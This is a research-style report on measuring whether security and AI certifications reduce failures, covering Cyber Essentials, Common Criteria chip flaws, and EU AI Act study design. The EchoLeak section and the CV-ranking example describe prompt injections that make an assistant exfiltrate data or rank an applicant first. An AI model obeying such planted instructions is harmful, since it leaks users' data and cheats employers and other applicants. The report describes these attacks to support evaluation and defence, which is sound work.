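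Firms often keep attacks quiet, as the insurance broker Marsh has pointed out, but they have a financial reason to tell their insurer, so claims are a useful outcome to compare. The published comparisons don't include the numbers of policies and claims, so a fall of 80% could mean 200 claims instead of 1,000, or 2 instead of 10. The rise from 60% to 92% might reflect better security, different groups of firms or chance.

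The UK government can't use its own records to compare security incidents at certified and uncertified organisations. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that tracks the UK parliament, a minister said the government knew which organisations held certificates but not whether they had reported an incident in the past year. In an older answer on the same site, the government said it also had no data on payouts from the insurance that comes with the certificate.

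That insurance makes the comparison harder to interpret. Certified organisations with a turnover below £20 million can get £25,000 of cover at no extra cost. Uncertified organisations with the same policy presumably had to buy it, and those that expect trouble are more likely to buy. Some certified organisations told DSIT's researchers that they already had larger policies, so they might claim on those instead. Both differences would make certified organisations appear safer even if certification had no effect on security.

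DSIT's survey of 606 current and former certificate holders also found signs that many were already careful about security. When asked how far they would have put the five controls in place without certification, they gave average scores between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10. These scores may be too high, because people tend to overrate their own diligence. But 26% of holders also used ISO 27001, a more demanding security standard, compared with 11% of organisations that had never held the certificate.

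On the other hand, 35% said they got certified mainly because a contract required it, and another 17% mainly because a customer did. Only 16% mainly wanted better security. A firm that certifies to win a contract need not be especially careful, so certification may select for careful firms less strongly here than in a purely voluntary scheme.

Suppose firms are either careful or careless, and certification changes nothing. For selection alone to produce an 80% difference in claim rates, careless firms must make at least five times as many claims as careful ones, and must also be at least five times as common in the uncertified group as in the certified group. If careful firms claim at a rate of 0.5% a year and careless ones at 5%, the difference requires something like 5% careless firms in the certified group and 70% in the uncertified group. The groups' claim rates are then 0.73% and 3.65%.

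Such sharp sorting seems unlikely in a scheme that many firms join because a customer insists. There is also direct evidence that the controls work. DSIT cites an analysis in which they mitigated 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls fully mitigated 69% of the vulnerabilities present and partly mitigated another 29%. Certification therefore probably prevents some claims by getting firms to adopt controls they would otherwise have skipped. But differences in the insurance could account for part of the 80%, and the public figures are not detailed enough to estimate how much.

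### How records can mislead

A vulnerability has to exist, someone has to find it, and someone has to report it before it appears in a database. The expected number of entries for a product is therefore

*R* = *F* × *d* × *r*

where *F* is the number of flaws, *d* the share that someone finds and *r* the share of those that reach the record. A researcher wants to compare *F* but can observe only *R*.

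Certification can attract dubious organisations, as with the sites that had TRUSTe seals, or careful ones, as with the firms in Cyber Essentials. Certified and uncertified organisations can also differ in size. About 31% of large private firms in the UK have Cyber Essentials, compared with 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. Large firms have more computers to attack but also more security staff, so a raw comparison of the two groups partly reflects the effect of size.

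Security records depend partly on which products researchers study and which firms criminals attack. Suppose a certified product has 20 flaws and its uncertified rival has 40. If researchers find half of the flaws in the certified product because governments use it, but only a tenth of those in the rival, a vulnerability database will list 10 flaws for the safer product and 4 for the other. Certification can also attract researchers. Researchers who attacked the chip in Google's Titan security key used public certification reports to find similar products. Criminals may target certified firms because those firms hold valuable government data.

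An earlier survey cited by DSIT found that 50% of Cyber Essentials holders said they had been targeted in the past year, compared with 24% of organisations that had never held the certificate. The scheme therefore looks harmful when judged by reported attacks, but very effective when judged by insurance claims. Certified firms may face more attacks, but they may also notice more of them. In DSIT's own survey, 64% of holders agreed that certification made them better at identifying a common attack.

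Vendors' documents can also hide flaws. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products found to have a vulnerability after certification. Several stated that the flaw was outside the evaluated part of the product, but gave the reasoning only in a confidential report. Withdrawn certificates are also weak evidence of flaws. The researchers found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, which suggests early withdrawal, but only two had a recorded vulnerability. The register doesn't explain why any of them ended.

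A count of incidents means little without the number of products and the time each was in use. Suppose 100 certified products have 30 incidents over five years, and 100 uncertified ones have 15 over two years. The certified products have twice as many incidents in total but fewer each year, at 6 per 100 products compared with 7.5. The number of users also matters, because a flaw in a popular product gives attackers more victims.

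Which products are counted can also change the result. The TRUSTe rate of 5.4% covers only members on the list of popular sites. The rate across all members in January 2006 was 3.4%, but there is no matching figure for less popular sites without the seal.

Researchers must also start following both groups at the same point. A product can count as certified only if it survives until its evaluation ends, so following uncertified products from launch will include early failures that the certified group cannot have. One solution is to start following each uncertified product at the same age as its certified counterpart.

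### What matching can repair

Matching compares each certified product with a similar uncertified one. The earlier study of website seals matched sites by category and popularity. For Cyber Essentials, a researcher could match firms by size, industry, turnover and insurance cover, which would remove the distortion from comparing large firms with tiny ones. DSIT's evaluation made the two survey groups similar in size and location, but project constraints ruled out detailed matching.

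Matching can account only for characteristics in the data, and few databases record how careful a manager is. An insurer could check for differences in care by comparing claims that certification shouldn't affect. If certified firms also make 40% fewer claims for burst pipes than the uncertified firms they are matched with, they are probably more careful in general, and certification explains less of the difference in cyber claims than it first appeared to.

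Comparing security records also cannot correct for differences in how much attention products get. A researcher could match products by number of users or by how many outside researchers study them, but it is better to choose an outcome that doesn't depend on who is looking, such as what the same team finds when it scans or attacks both groups with the same budget.

### Before and after, with a control group

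Another approach is to measure the same firms before and after certification. A fall in incidents does not by itself show that certification helped, because incidents may have fallen everywhere, for instance after a vendor fixed a serious flaw in a widely used program. The researcher therefore subtracts the change among uncertified firms, a method called difference-in-differences. The table shows invented figures for the share of shops using refund assistants that suffered a fraud in each year.

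| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops whose assistants gained a certificate | 6% | 3% | −3 points |
| Shops whose assistants did not | 5% | 4% | −1 point |

The estimated effect is −3 − (−1) = −2 percentage points. Comparing only the final year would give −1 point, because the shops that certified started with more fraud. Edelman could have used the same subtraction to separate any improvement that TRUSTe produced from the poor quality of its applicants if SiteAdvisor had tested the sites before they joined.

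The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without certification. A researcher can check whether the groups followed the same trend for several years before certification, although they could still diverge later. The assumption fails if shops seek a certificate after an unusually bad year, since their losses would probably have fallen anyway. This may be a minor problem for Cyber Essentials, because almost nobody in DSIT's survey gave an earlier incident as the main reason for certifying.

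Changes in reporting are a bigger problem. If a firm gets better at noticing attacks through certification, its recorded incidents may rise even as its security improves, and the control group will not show the same rise. This affects insurance claims less than a firm's own count of attacks, because large losses are hard to overlook.

DSIT's evaluators considered surveying organisations before certification and again at least a year later. They instead compared certified and uncertified organisations once, because that was quicker and the scheme had already been running for years. A new scheme could run the first survey before issuing any certificates.

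### Staggered deadlines

Difference-in-differences is still weak if firms choose when to certify, because a firm may certify just as it hires a security team. A legal deadline removes much of that choice. If a regulator requires some firms to certify this year and similar firms next year, the later group shows what would have happened to the first group without the requirement. Governments often phase in rules for practical reasons, as the EU is doing with the AI Act.

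The comparison should include every firm in each group, because dropping those that missed their deadline would bring back the selection bias that comparing by deadline is meant to avoid. Suppose that, in the year between the deadlines, 90% of the early group and 30% of the later group are certified, and 4.4% of the early group and 5.0% of the later group suffer an incident. The earlier deadline then reduced incidents by 0.6 percentage points across the whole group. Since it also raised the share of certified firms by 60 points, certification reduced the risk of an incident by 0.6/0.6, or 1 percentage point, for firms that certified because of the deadline. This assumes that the deadline reduced incidents only through certification.

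Detecting an effect that size, 4.4% versus 5.0%, with 80% power takes about 19,500 firms in each group by the formula given earlier for comparing two groups. Cyber Essentials had 31,294 certified organisations in February 2024, so even a national scheme might be too small unless the effect is larger or the study uses a more common outcome, such as successful test attacks.

The groups also have to be comparable. Regulators often start with large firms or risky products, whose security may already have been changing at a different rate. A sharp threshold in the rule, such as 250 employees, helps because firms with 240 and 260 staff are probably much alike. Firms may also start preparing long before their deadline, which makes the later group safer during the comparison and so makes the effect look smaller. Once the second deadline has passed, the early group is a poor control for the later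 one, because its own benefit from certification may still be growing or fading.

The UK created a similar opportunity in 2014, when it began to require Cyber Essentials for some central government contracts. A researcher could compare suppliers that the rule affected with similar firms that sold to other customers, before and after the change. The scheme's operator knows which firms certified and when, so the only missing data are insurers' firm-level claims records for both groups.

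## Trace incidents back to the certificate

Comparing security records can show whether certified products fail less often than others, but not why a particular certified product failed. To find out why, a researcher has to check that failure against the certificate, the audit file and the product's version history.

### Five questions about a failure

Suppose a customer tricks the certified refund assistant into paying a false refund. The researcher obtains the documents and, if possible, a saved copy of the certified version, and then asks:

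1. Was the failed component part of the target of evaluation, meaning the exact product, version and configuration that the assessment covered? If the customer used live chat and the auditor assessed only email, the flaw was outside the scope.
2. Was the deployed version the certified one? If not, the researcher repeats the attack on the certified version. If the attack fails there, a later change introduced the flaw.
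3. Was the attack within the threat model? If the customer sent a doctored photograph and the auditor assumed text only, it was not.
4. Would the required tests have found the flaw? If so, the auditor skipped a test or did it badly. If not, the standard needs a better test. Either way, the flaw was present but missed.
5. Did the auditor find the flaw and pass the product anyway? If the auditor's notes record it and the report leaves it out, the cause is "seen and not reported".

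These answers link the failure to the five causes defined earlier. The researcher should answer all five questions even after finding a cause, because a failure can have more than one, as when a customer sends a doctored photograph through the live chat. Allowing the answer "undetermined" also helps, since audit files are often confidential and a coder who has to choose will guess.

The fourth question is the easiest to get wrong, because people who know about a flaw tend to think any competent test would have caught it. A fairer check is to give the required test plan and the certified version to testers who haven't heard about the incident, and see whether they find the flaw.

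Two people should code each case separately and report how often they agreed before discussing their differences. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) did this for the related task of classifying why one Common Criteria certificate refers to another. Two researchers drafted the categories from separate samples of 100 references each. They then independently labelled 400 references, using "unknown" when they couldn't decide. They agreed on 82% of the references with five categories and on 94% with two broader ones.

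Some agreement happens by chance. If both coders put 60% of incidents in one category and 10% in each of the other four, they would agree by chance on 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 40% of incidents. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. With 82% agreement, kappa would be (0.82 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.70.

### EUCLEAK: a flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

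Infineon makes secure chips that create and store secret keys inside products such as passports and the YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites. The chips are meant to protect the keys even from someone holding the device. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed how to extract a key from a YubiKey 5 by recording its chip's electromagnetic signals.

The attack targets the digital signatures that the chip produces when its owner logs in. For each signature, the chip picks a new random number *k* and calculates

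*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

Here *d* is the secret key, *h* is a short code calculated from the message, *r* and *s* make up the signature, and *N* is a fixed public number. Anyone who learns *k* can rearrange the formula to get the secret key:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*

Infineon's software took more or less time to calculate *k*⁻¹ depending on the number it was working on, and the signals revealed these differences. The software first multiplied *k* by another random number to disguise it, but that number was too short to protect *k*. Infineon's fix was to use a longer one.

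An attacker needs a few minutes with the opened device, about €10,000 of equipment and up to a day of computing. If the website also asks for a password, the attacker has to steal that too. Roche therefore advises people to keep using their YubiKeys, which is still safer than logging in without one.

The first three questions have fairly clear answers. The YubiKey's chip and its version of the software library appear together in a Common Criteria certificate, so the component was in scope and the version matched. Physical attacks were within the threat model because laboratories evaluate these chips at the highest level of resistance to attack.

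The fourth is harder. Roche knew of no earlier attack of this type on the method that Infineon used to calculate *k*⁻¹, and a 2020 paper had described that method as safe. But attacks on a closely related method had been public since at least 2017, and Roche noticed the uneven timing early on and was surprised to see it in such a sensitive operation. The laboratories could also read the source code, which he could not. An evaluator could reasonably have questioned the timing, although Roche needed two years of intermittent work to turn it into a working attack. The best code is "present but missed", with a note that the technique was new. The detailed evaluation reports are confidential, so outsiders can't rule out that a laboratory saw the uneven timing and accepted it.

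Roche estimates that the flaw existed for more than 14 years and was missed by about 80 evaluations. If the evaluations had been independent and each had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all of them missing it would have been under 2%. But many covered successive versions of the same chips, and Janovsky and colleagues note that the laboratory that first evaluates a product usually does the later evaluations too. One laboratory's blind spot could therefore account for many of the misses.

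No one can calculate a detection rate from EUCLEAK either, since it became famous because the laboratories missed it. If they had caught ten similar flaws before the chips went on sale, Infineon would have fixed them and the public would probably never have heard of them.

The fix also took time to reach customers. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, switched to its own software in May 2024, but owners can't update older keys. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that Germany's certification authority, the BSI, later issued three new certificates for Infineon chips with corrected software and was still analysing other products.

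### ROCA: one flaw behind many certificates

ROCA, an earlier flaw in Infineon's software, affected another type of key. The software generated keys with a recognisable pattern, so an attacker could work out the secret key from the public one. Estonia's identity cards, which Estonians could use to vote online, used the software.

A report from an Austrian e-health provider went to all EU members on 20 June 2017. It named two affected card products and the company that had put them together, but not Infineon. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections.

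Janovsky and colleagues tested whether someone could have used the public certificates to warn Estonia sooner. They started from the two named products, followed the references in their certificates to two Infineon chips, and looked for every certificate that referred to those chips. They found more than a hundred, but not the one for Estonia's card, which used a different certified chip with the same software library. To find it, someone would have had to realise that the products shared the library and search for its version number.

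Finding the affected certificates was difficult even after ROCA became public. The US vulnerability database initially listed only security chips in computers as affected, leaving out the many smartcards that used the same library. A search for the library's version number on the official Common Criteria website found 32 certificates. The researchers' program linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16.

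ROCA counts as "present but missed" for the chips, since their certificates covered the faulty library. When a card is built on a certified chip, the card maker mainly has to show that the card uses the chip correctly, so the laboratory evaluating the card doesn't repeat the chip's evaluation. Counting every affected card as a separate failure would make one missed flaw look like dozens, so it is better to code the flaw once and list the certificates that depended on the faulty part.

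In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky and colleagues found that 62% of certified smartcards and similar devices reuse something from another certified product. An Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw had the most dependents, with 77 products referring back to it directly or through other products. In November 2023, the ten most relied-on products affected 23% of all smartcards with a valid certificate.

However, a reference does not prove that a product is vulnerable. The researchers checked 245 references by hand, in groups of products connected to a widely used one, and found that in 170 (69%), one product used the other as a component. The rest were made for other reasons, such as shared parts. Even a product that contains the faulty component may not use the faulty function. Some German identity cards contain chips of the type that Roche attacked, but according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning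 attack*, the cards are not vulnerable.

The code can also depend on which certificate the researcher is checking. In the Minerva attack, researchers extracted keys from a certified smartcard, the Athena IDProtect, by measuring how long it took to sign. The card used a certified library with two sets of functions, one secure and one fast, and the library's documents stated that the fast set had no protection against certain attacks of this general type. The card's developers probably used the fast set by mistake. Because the library's certificate excluded the weakness, the flaw counts as "outside the scope" for that certificate and "present but missed" for the card's own.

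### Flaws that the vendor calls out of scope

A researcher shouldn't simply accept the vendor's answer to the scope question. Several of the 25 Common Criteria maintenance updates discussed earlier declared a flaw out of scope for confidential reasons. One update dealt with a vulnerable feature, already off by default, by changing the product's instructions so that it would stay off. The vulnerable code apparently remained in the product. A customer who switched the feature on would no longer be using the certified configuration, so a coder would have to classify any resulting attack as out of scope, even though the vendor had known about the danger.

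Vendors sometimes respond to a vulnerability by narrowing what the certificate covers instead of fixing the product, as *Chain of trust* describes. This can be reasonable if nobody can update the component, but it would let a vendor reclassify a flaw that certification missed as out of scope. The coder should therefore use the scope as it stood when the failed product was certified. If the vendor's reasoning is secret, the coder should use the label "vendor says out of scope" instead of "out of scope".

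Certificates may not be enough to establish whether a product contains a vulnerable component. After one vulnerability was discovered, four certificates were archived together, and vendors soon obtained new ones that reused the old evaluation results. A later certificate for an electronic passport still listed the compromised components, but the vendor's specification for the passport left them out. One of the two documents may have been out of date.

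To reduce such problems, Janovsky and colleagues recommend publishing the vendors' confidential analyses, with an identifier for every flaw considered and a reason for each one judged out of scope. They also want certifiers to state why a certificate ended. Both changes would cost little compared with the evaluation itself and would let outsiders answer the first and last of the five questions in many more cases.

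### Target: a compliant company with little public evidence

In 2013, criminals stole the details of 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, although the company was marked as compliant with the payment-card standard. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the theft to insecure practices in Target's internal networks.

Those facts leave most of the five questions open, although people often cite the case as proof that compliance doesn't work. A remote scan could not have covered the internal networks. A merchant of Target's size would normally also need an on-site audit, in which an assessor checks network settings and software updates and interviews staff, so the networks were probably in scope. The insecure practices could have started after the audit, or the assessor could have missed them or left them out of the report. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, and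 the evidence doesn't show which one occurred, so the right code is "undetermined". A researcher would need the assessor's report and a record of how the network changed between the audit and the theft to choose between them.

### EchoLeak: a certified AI assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. EchoLeak was a flaw that let an outsider steal some of that material by sending a single email. Instructions in the email could make Copilot put private data into the address of a link to the attacker's server. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* describes it as an extended version of an attack already seen in many other products. Those attacks often depend on the victim clicking the link, but EchoLeak needed no click. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* explains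 that it got past both Microsoft's filter for malicious instructions and its removal of links.

Researchers at the security company Aim Labs found the flaw. Microsoft has said that no attacker used it to reach customers' data, according to the technology news site Windows Central. EchoLeak therefore shows that a certified product had a weakness, but it is not a known case of data theft.

The dates below for the flaw come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Those for the certificate come from Bell (2025), *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*, and Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues*.

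| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aim Labs reports the flaw to Microsoft |
| 25 March 2025 | Microsoft announces that Copilot has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| May 2025 | Microsoft completes the fix |
| 11 June 2025 | Aim Labs publishes its findings |
| March 2026 | Copilot passes its recertification audit |

Microsoft therefore knew about a serious flaw it had not finished fixing on the day it announced the certificate. This is still not a clear case of "seen and not reported", because resistance to malicious emails was outside the certificate's scope. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Copilot and Copilot Chat as the services covered, but the auditor certified how Microsoft manages them.

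The question about versions doesn't really apply either, because a management certificate isn't tied to a version of the product. Between the two audits, Microsoft made GPT-5 the default model and offered Anthropic's models as an alternative, and the certification continued. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that the 2026 audit ended with no non-conformities and no suggested improvements. This result is compatible with EchoLeak, because a company with a sound procedure for handling flaws can still have flaws in its product.

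A fairer test of the certificate would be to check how Microsoft handled the report. The fix took about four months, but that alone doesn't show whether the auditor missed anything. The researcher would compare that time with the deadlines in Microsoft's own procedures and find out whether the auditor asked about unresolved security reports. If Microsoft had broken its own rules and the auditor hadn't noticed, the auditor would have missed a problem within the certificate's scope.

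Some descriptions of the certificate overstate what it covers. The consultancy EY, which tested Copilot's features against the standard before certification, says this work demonstrated "not just compliance, but resilience and readiness at scale". A customer could easily take "resilience" to include resistance to attack. Microsoft also tells customers that they can use Copilot's certificate in their own compliance assessments, though an assessor must still examine how they have set up Copilot. Reliance on one certificate could therefore spread through AI products much as it did through smartcards.

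### Recalls of AI medical devices

Recalls of authorised AI medical devices are another possible source of cases, but the researcher first has to separate attacks from ordinary malfunctions. A program that measures tumours wrongly after a hospital buys a new scanner has malfunctioned, whereas an intruder who alters scans on the hospital's network to hide tumours has attacked it. A manufacturer may also recall a device because someone has found a vulnerability that no one has yet exploited.

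A study of recalls should count these three groups separately and apply the five questions only to the attacks and the exploitable flaws. If 46 of 50 recalls were malfunctions, 3 were flaws that nobody had exploited and 1 was an attack, the study could provide plenty of evidence about how reliable authorised devices are, but very little about their adversarial robustness. Official recall notices are often short, so the two coders should also record how often they had too little information to tell an attack from a malfunction.

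### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

The five questions can identify the cause of a failure, but not how often certified products fail. To calculate that, a researcher would also need to know how many certified products attackers tried and failed to break, and hardly anyone records unsuccessful attacks.

Counting how many breached companies held a certificate doesn't show whether certification reduces risk. Rahaman and colleagues note that many merchants that suffered data breaches were known to be compliant. But the rules require every merchant to comply, so this would be true even if compliance worked well. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 merchants are compliant and 1% of them suffer a breach, compared with 5% of the other 500. Compliant merchants would then have 95 breaches and the rest would have 25. Compliant merchants would account for 79% of the breaches, although their risk is only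 a fifth as high.

The mix of causes among known incidents can also mislead. Outsiders can often establish from public documents that a component was out of scope, but they need the auditor's notes to show that the auditor saw a flaw and did not report it. "Seen and not reported" will therefore be rare in any collection of public cases, however common it is. Researchers should publish the number of undetermined cases alongside the count for each cause, so that readers can see how much the totals might change.

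### Few documented attacks on machine learning

There are also few real attacks on AI systems to study. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris cite earlier reviews that found almost none. A 2021 review of attacks on recommender systems, which suggest products or films, documented none in actual use. A 2022 survey of poisoning attacks, in which an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from, found no real examples either.

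Both reviews predate the spread of assistants like Copilot, which read messages from strangers and can act on them. They may also have missed attacks that nobody noticed. Raff and colleagues cite a study of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to making their models robust. They also cite other research that found most practitioners unfamiliar with attacks on machine learning. A company that isn't looking for such an attack may record it as an ordinary error or fraud.

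The count also depends on which incidents qualify. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. Raff and colleagues mention this as an example of the harm people can do to a model, but they don't consider it adversarial in the technical sense because the users did it by hand, without using machine learning to find the weakness. By that standard, a customer who talks the refund assistant into a false refund might not count either, though the shop would lose the same amount of money.

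Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need robust models yet and can often protect themselves more cheaply by changing the system around the model. Their argument depends on how common attacks are. They compare an ordinary model, which has accuracy *A* on normal inputs and fails on every attack, with a robust one, which is less accurate by *z* but does equally well on normal and attacked inputs. If a share *p* of inputs are attacks and every error costs the same, the robust model is worthwhile only if

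*z* < *Ap*

This leaves out the extra cost of training a robust model. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model may be at most 0.95 percentage points less accurate.

They acknowledge that a successful attack may do far more damage than an ordinary error. If it does ten times as much, the same calculation allows the robust model to lose about 8.7 points. But if only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the acceptable loss falls to about 0.1 points, even at that level of damage. A company that estimates *p* from published incidents could therefore reject a defence it needs, because the attacks that would justify it are missing from the record.

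## Plan a study under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will fill some gaps in the public record, because it requires providers of high-risk AI systems to register most of them, document their tests and report serious incidents. These rules probably wouldn't cover the shop's refund assistant, since the Act doesn't list paying refunds as a high-risk use. It does list ranking job applicants, so suppose a company sells a CV-ranking tool, and an unqualified applicant hides an instruction to rank their CV first in white text on its white background.

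### What the Act requires, and from when

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The hidden text falls under cybersecurity because it is a deliberate attack.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law postponed them a week before that date. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in both the technical standards and the member states' arrangements for conformity assessment. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the full text with the changes marked.

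| New date | Systems |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Stand-alone systems in eight areas, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and biometrics |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, toys and lifts |
| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities |

The amendment also made the second group smaller. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it moved most AI in machinery out of the Act's high-risk rules and narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to exclude AI that only assists users or improves performance.

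Systems on the market before the deadline are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, and any study of the Act's effects has to account for this. The law firm Cooley says the exemption applies to a type and model, so a provider that sold one copy before the deadline may keep selling more. A CV-ranking tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting Article 15. Few AI products stay the same for that long, but a provider and a regulator might well disagree about whether a new language model inside the tool is a significant change.

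### Who assesses the system

In seven of the eight stand-alone areas, including hiring, providers assess their own systems without outside involvement. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the technical documentation shows compliance, and that the development process and later monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, so for most stand-alone systems a "pass" will be the provider's own statement.

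The exception is biometric systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or read their emotions. A provider may assess such a system itself only if it has fully applied the harmonised standards; otherwise it needs a notified body. If the police or the immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that oversees products on sale) acts as the notified body. Software that only confirms a person's claimed identity is not on the list, so the selfie checks that the US government tested would mostly fall outside these rules.

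AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product. For much medical software, that already means a notified body.

Notified bodies start by reviewing the provider's documents. They can ask for more evidence or tests, and they have to run tests themselves if the provider's are unsatisfactory. They get access to the trained model, which white-box testing requires, only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. Their certificates last up to four years for stand-alone systems and five for products, but a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

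The Act makes it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. A provider must declare that it has not applied to another notified body for the same assessment, and notified bodies must tell one another about refusals. The provider still pays the notified body and, with one exception, chooses it. When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model and that system needs an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment and delegates it to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. This resembles half of the Gujarat reform. The exception will apply to few systems, because it excludes AI in regulated products and most stand-alone systems need no outside assessor.

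### Standards and notified bodies are not ready

Harmonised standards give providers a presumption of conformity and determine whether a biometrics provider may assess itself. The Council of the European Union's *Harmonised standards in support of AI Act* lists five basic standards in preparation, covering trustworthiness, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The European Commission expected the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to publish the first ones in 2026. The Commission must then review each standard before the presumption takes effect.

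The most relevant draft covers the cybersecurity of AI systems. Its catalogue entry, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), lists a public comment period from 15 May to 14 July 2026. Those comments may not improve the first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft with enough support can skip the final vote, and the two bodies then address comments in the next version.

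The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is encouraging in some respects. It has clauses on adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, red-team testing and acceptance criteria. It also defines "indirect prompt injection", an attack hidden in material that the system reads later, which is what the dishonest applicant is trying. A researcher would learn much more from an assessment that followed these clauses than from a bare "pass".

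The standard probably won't supply a common threshold, though. The draft promises "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, but its clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for numerical limits for every type of system. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, providers may use another measure instead, as long as they justify it in their documentation. The draft also states that it offers no guarantee against all possible attacks, so a single successful attack won't show that a provider broke the standard.

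Notified bodies are also behind schedule. Those that already assess products such as medical devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, eight weeks after the first deadline. The Commission publishes a list of designated bodies, so a researcher can count them. If the standards still aren't ready by December 2027, every new high-risk biometric system will need an outside assessor, and there may be few to choose from.

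### The separate duty to attack general-purpose models

Article 55 already applies to the most capable general-purpose models, such as the large language models on which other companies build products. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, and protect them with adequate cybersecurity. These duties began in August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026.

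The Act requires providers to test their models, but it sets no maximum success rate for attacks and provides no certificate. A provider can show that it complies by following an official code of practice, and the AI Office can ask for the test results. If the results are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for these models but an "appropriate" level for high-risk systems, which could mean two different standards. But the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions use the same word for both, so the difference may be an accident of the English wording. They also find no requirement that general-purpose models withstand accidental disturbances, such as noisy data.

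The Commission must publish a list of the models that Article 55 covers, so a researcher can attack every model on it now, as far as the providers' terms allow, and compare the results with what the providers have published. The results won't apply to the CV-ranking tool, even if it runs on one of these models, because its developer has added instructions, filters and other software.

### Missing thresholds

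Article 15 gives no value for *c*, the claimed attack success rate in the robustness gap. Nolte and colleagues identify several places where its wording leaves room for argument:

- **The required level.** A system must be "as resilient as possible" against accidental errors, but only "resilient" against attacks, with measures appropriate to the circumstances and risks. They conclude that the duty is slightly weaker for attacks, perhaps because providers have less control over attackers than over their own mistakes.
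- **The meaning of cybersecurity.** A certificate under an older law, the EU Cybersecurity Act, can count as proof of cybersecurity under the AI Act. But the older law covers accidents as well as attacks, so the certificate may rest on a different definition from the requirement it is supposed to satisfy.
- **Consistency.** The Act doesn't define it. Nolte and colleagues suggest measuring how much performance varies over time, but nobody has set a limit. If hidden text fools the CV-ranking tool 4% of the time in March, 11% in June and 5% in September, the provider and a critic could each claim to be right.
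- **Parts and wholes.** They read Article 15 as requiring a separate assessment of each component, followed by a combined result, but the Act gives no method for combining them. Suppose a filter removes 90% of hidden instructions and the model obeys 30% of those it receives. Multiplying the two failure rates gives an attack success rate of 3%. An applicant who words the text to get past the filter every time could succeed 30% of the time.

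The provider also chooses the metric. Suppose the tool handles 900 of 1,000 applications correctly. Then 20 applicants add hidden text that works every time. The tool had previously judged 18 of them correctly, so overall accuracy falls from 90% to 88.2%. That looks like good robustness, although the attack success rate is 100%. Nolte and colleagues call for research into this kind of "robustness hacking".

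Article 9 of the Act partly addresses this problem by requiring providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have set in advance. A provider that complies will have a value for *c* in its files, but it picks the value itself and has no duty to publish it. Suppose testers fool the tool in 18% of attacked applications and the threshold in the provider's files is 5%. An authority with access to the files can report a gap of 13 percentage points, while a researcher without access can report only the 18%.

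Some providers may not set thresholds at all. *ComplianceAtlas* was tested on 41 compliance questionnaire answers about nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps. Seven of the systems had gaps in more than one area. The paper's list of gap types includes both missing thresholds and missing adversarial tests. Nine systems are too few to estimate how common either problem is, but a regulator could use these two labels to check files before anyone attacks a product.

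### What data the Act will produce

| Record | Contents | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Provider, purpose, countries, status, any certificate, declaration of conformity, instructions for use | The public, with exceptions |
| Notified bodies' decisions | Certificates with their conclusions and conditions, refusals, withdrawals | National authorities and, in part, other notified bodies |
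| Technical file | Version, design, robustness metrics, signed test reports, security measures, later changes | Authorities on request, and the notified body if there is one |
| Post-market monitoring | The system's performance over its lifetime | The provider, and authorities on request |
| Serious-incident reports | What happened, usually within 15 days of the provider learning of it | National authorities or the AI Office, and the Commission |
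| Automatic logs | Events the system recorded, kept for at least six months | The provider, and authorities on request |

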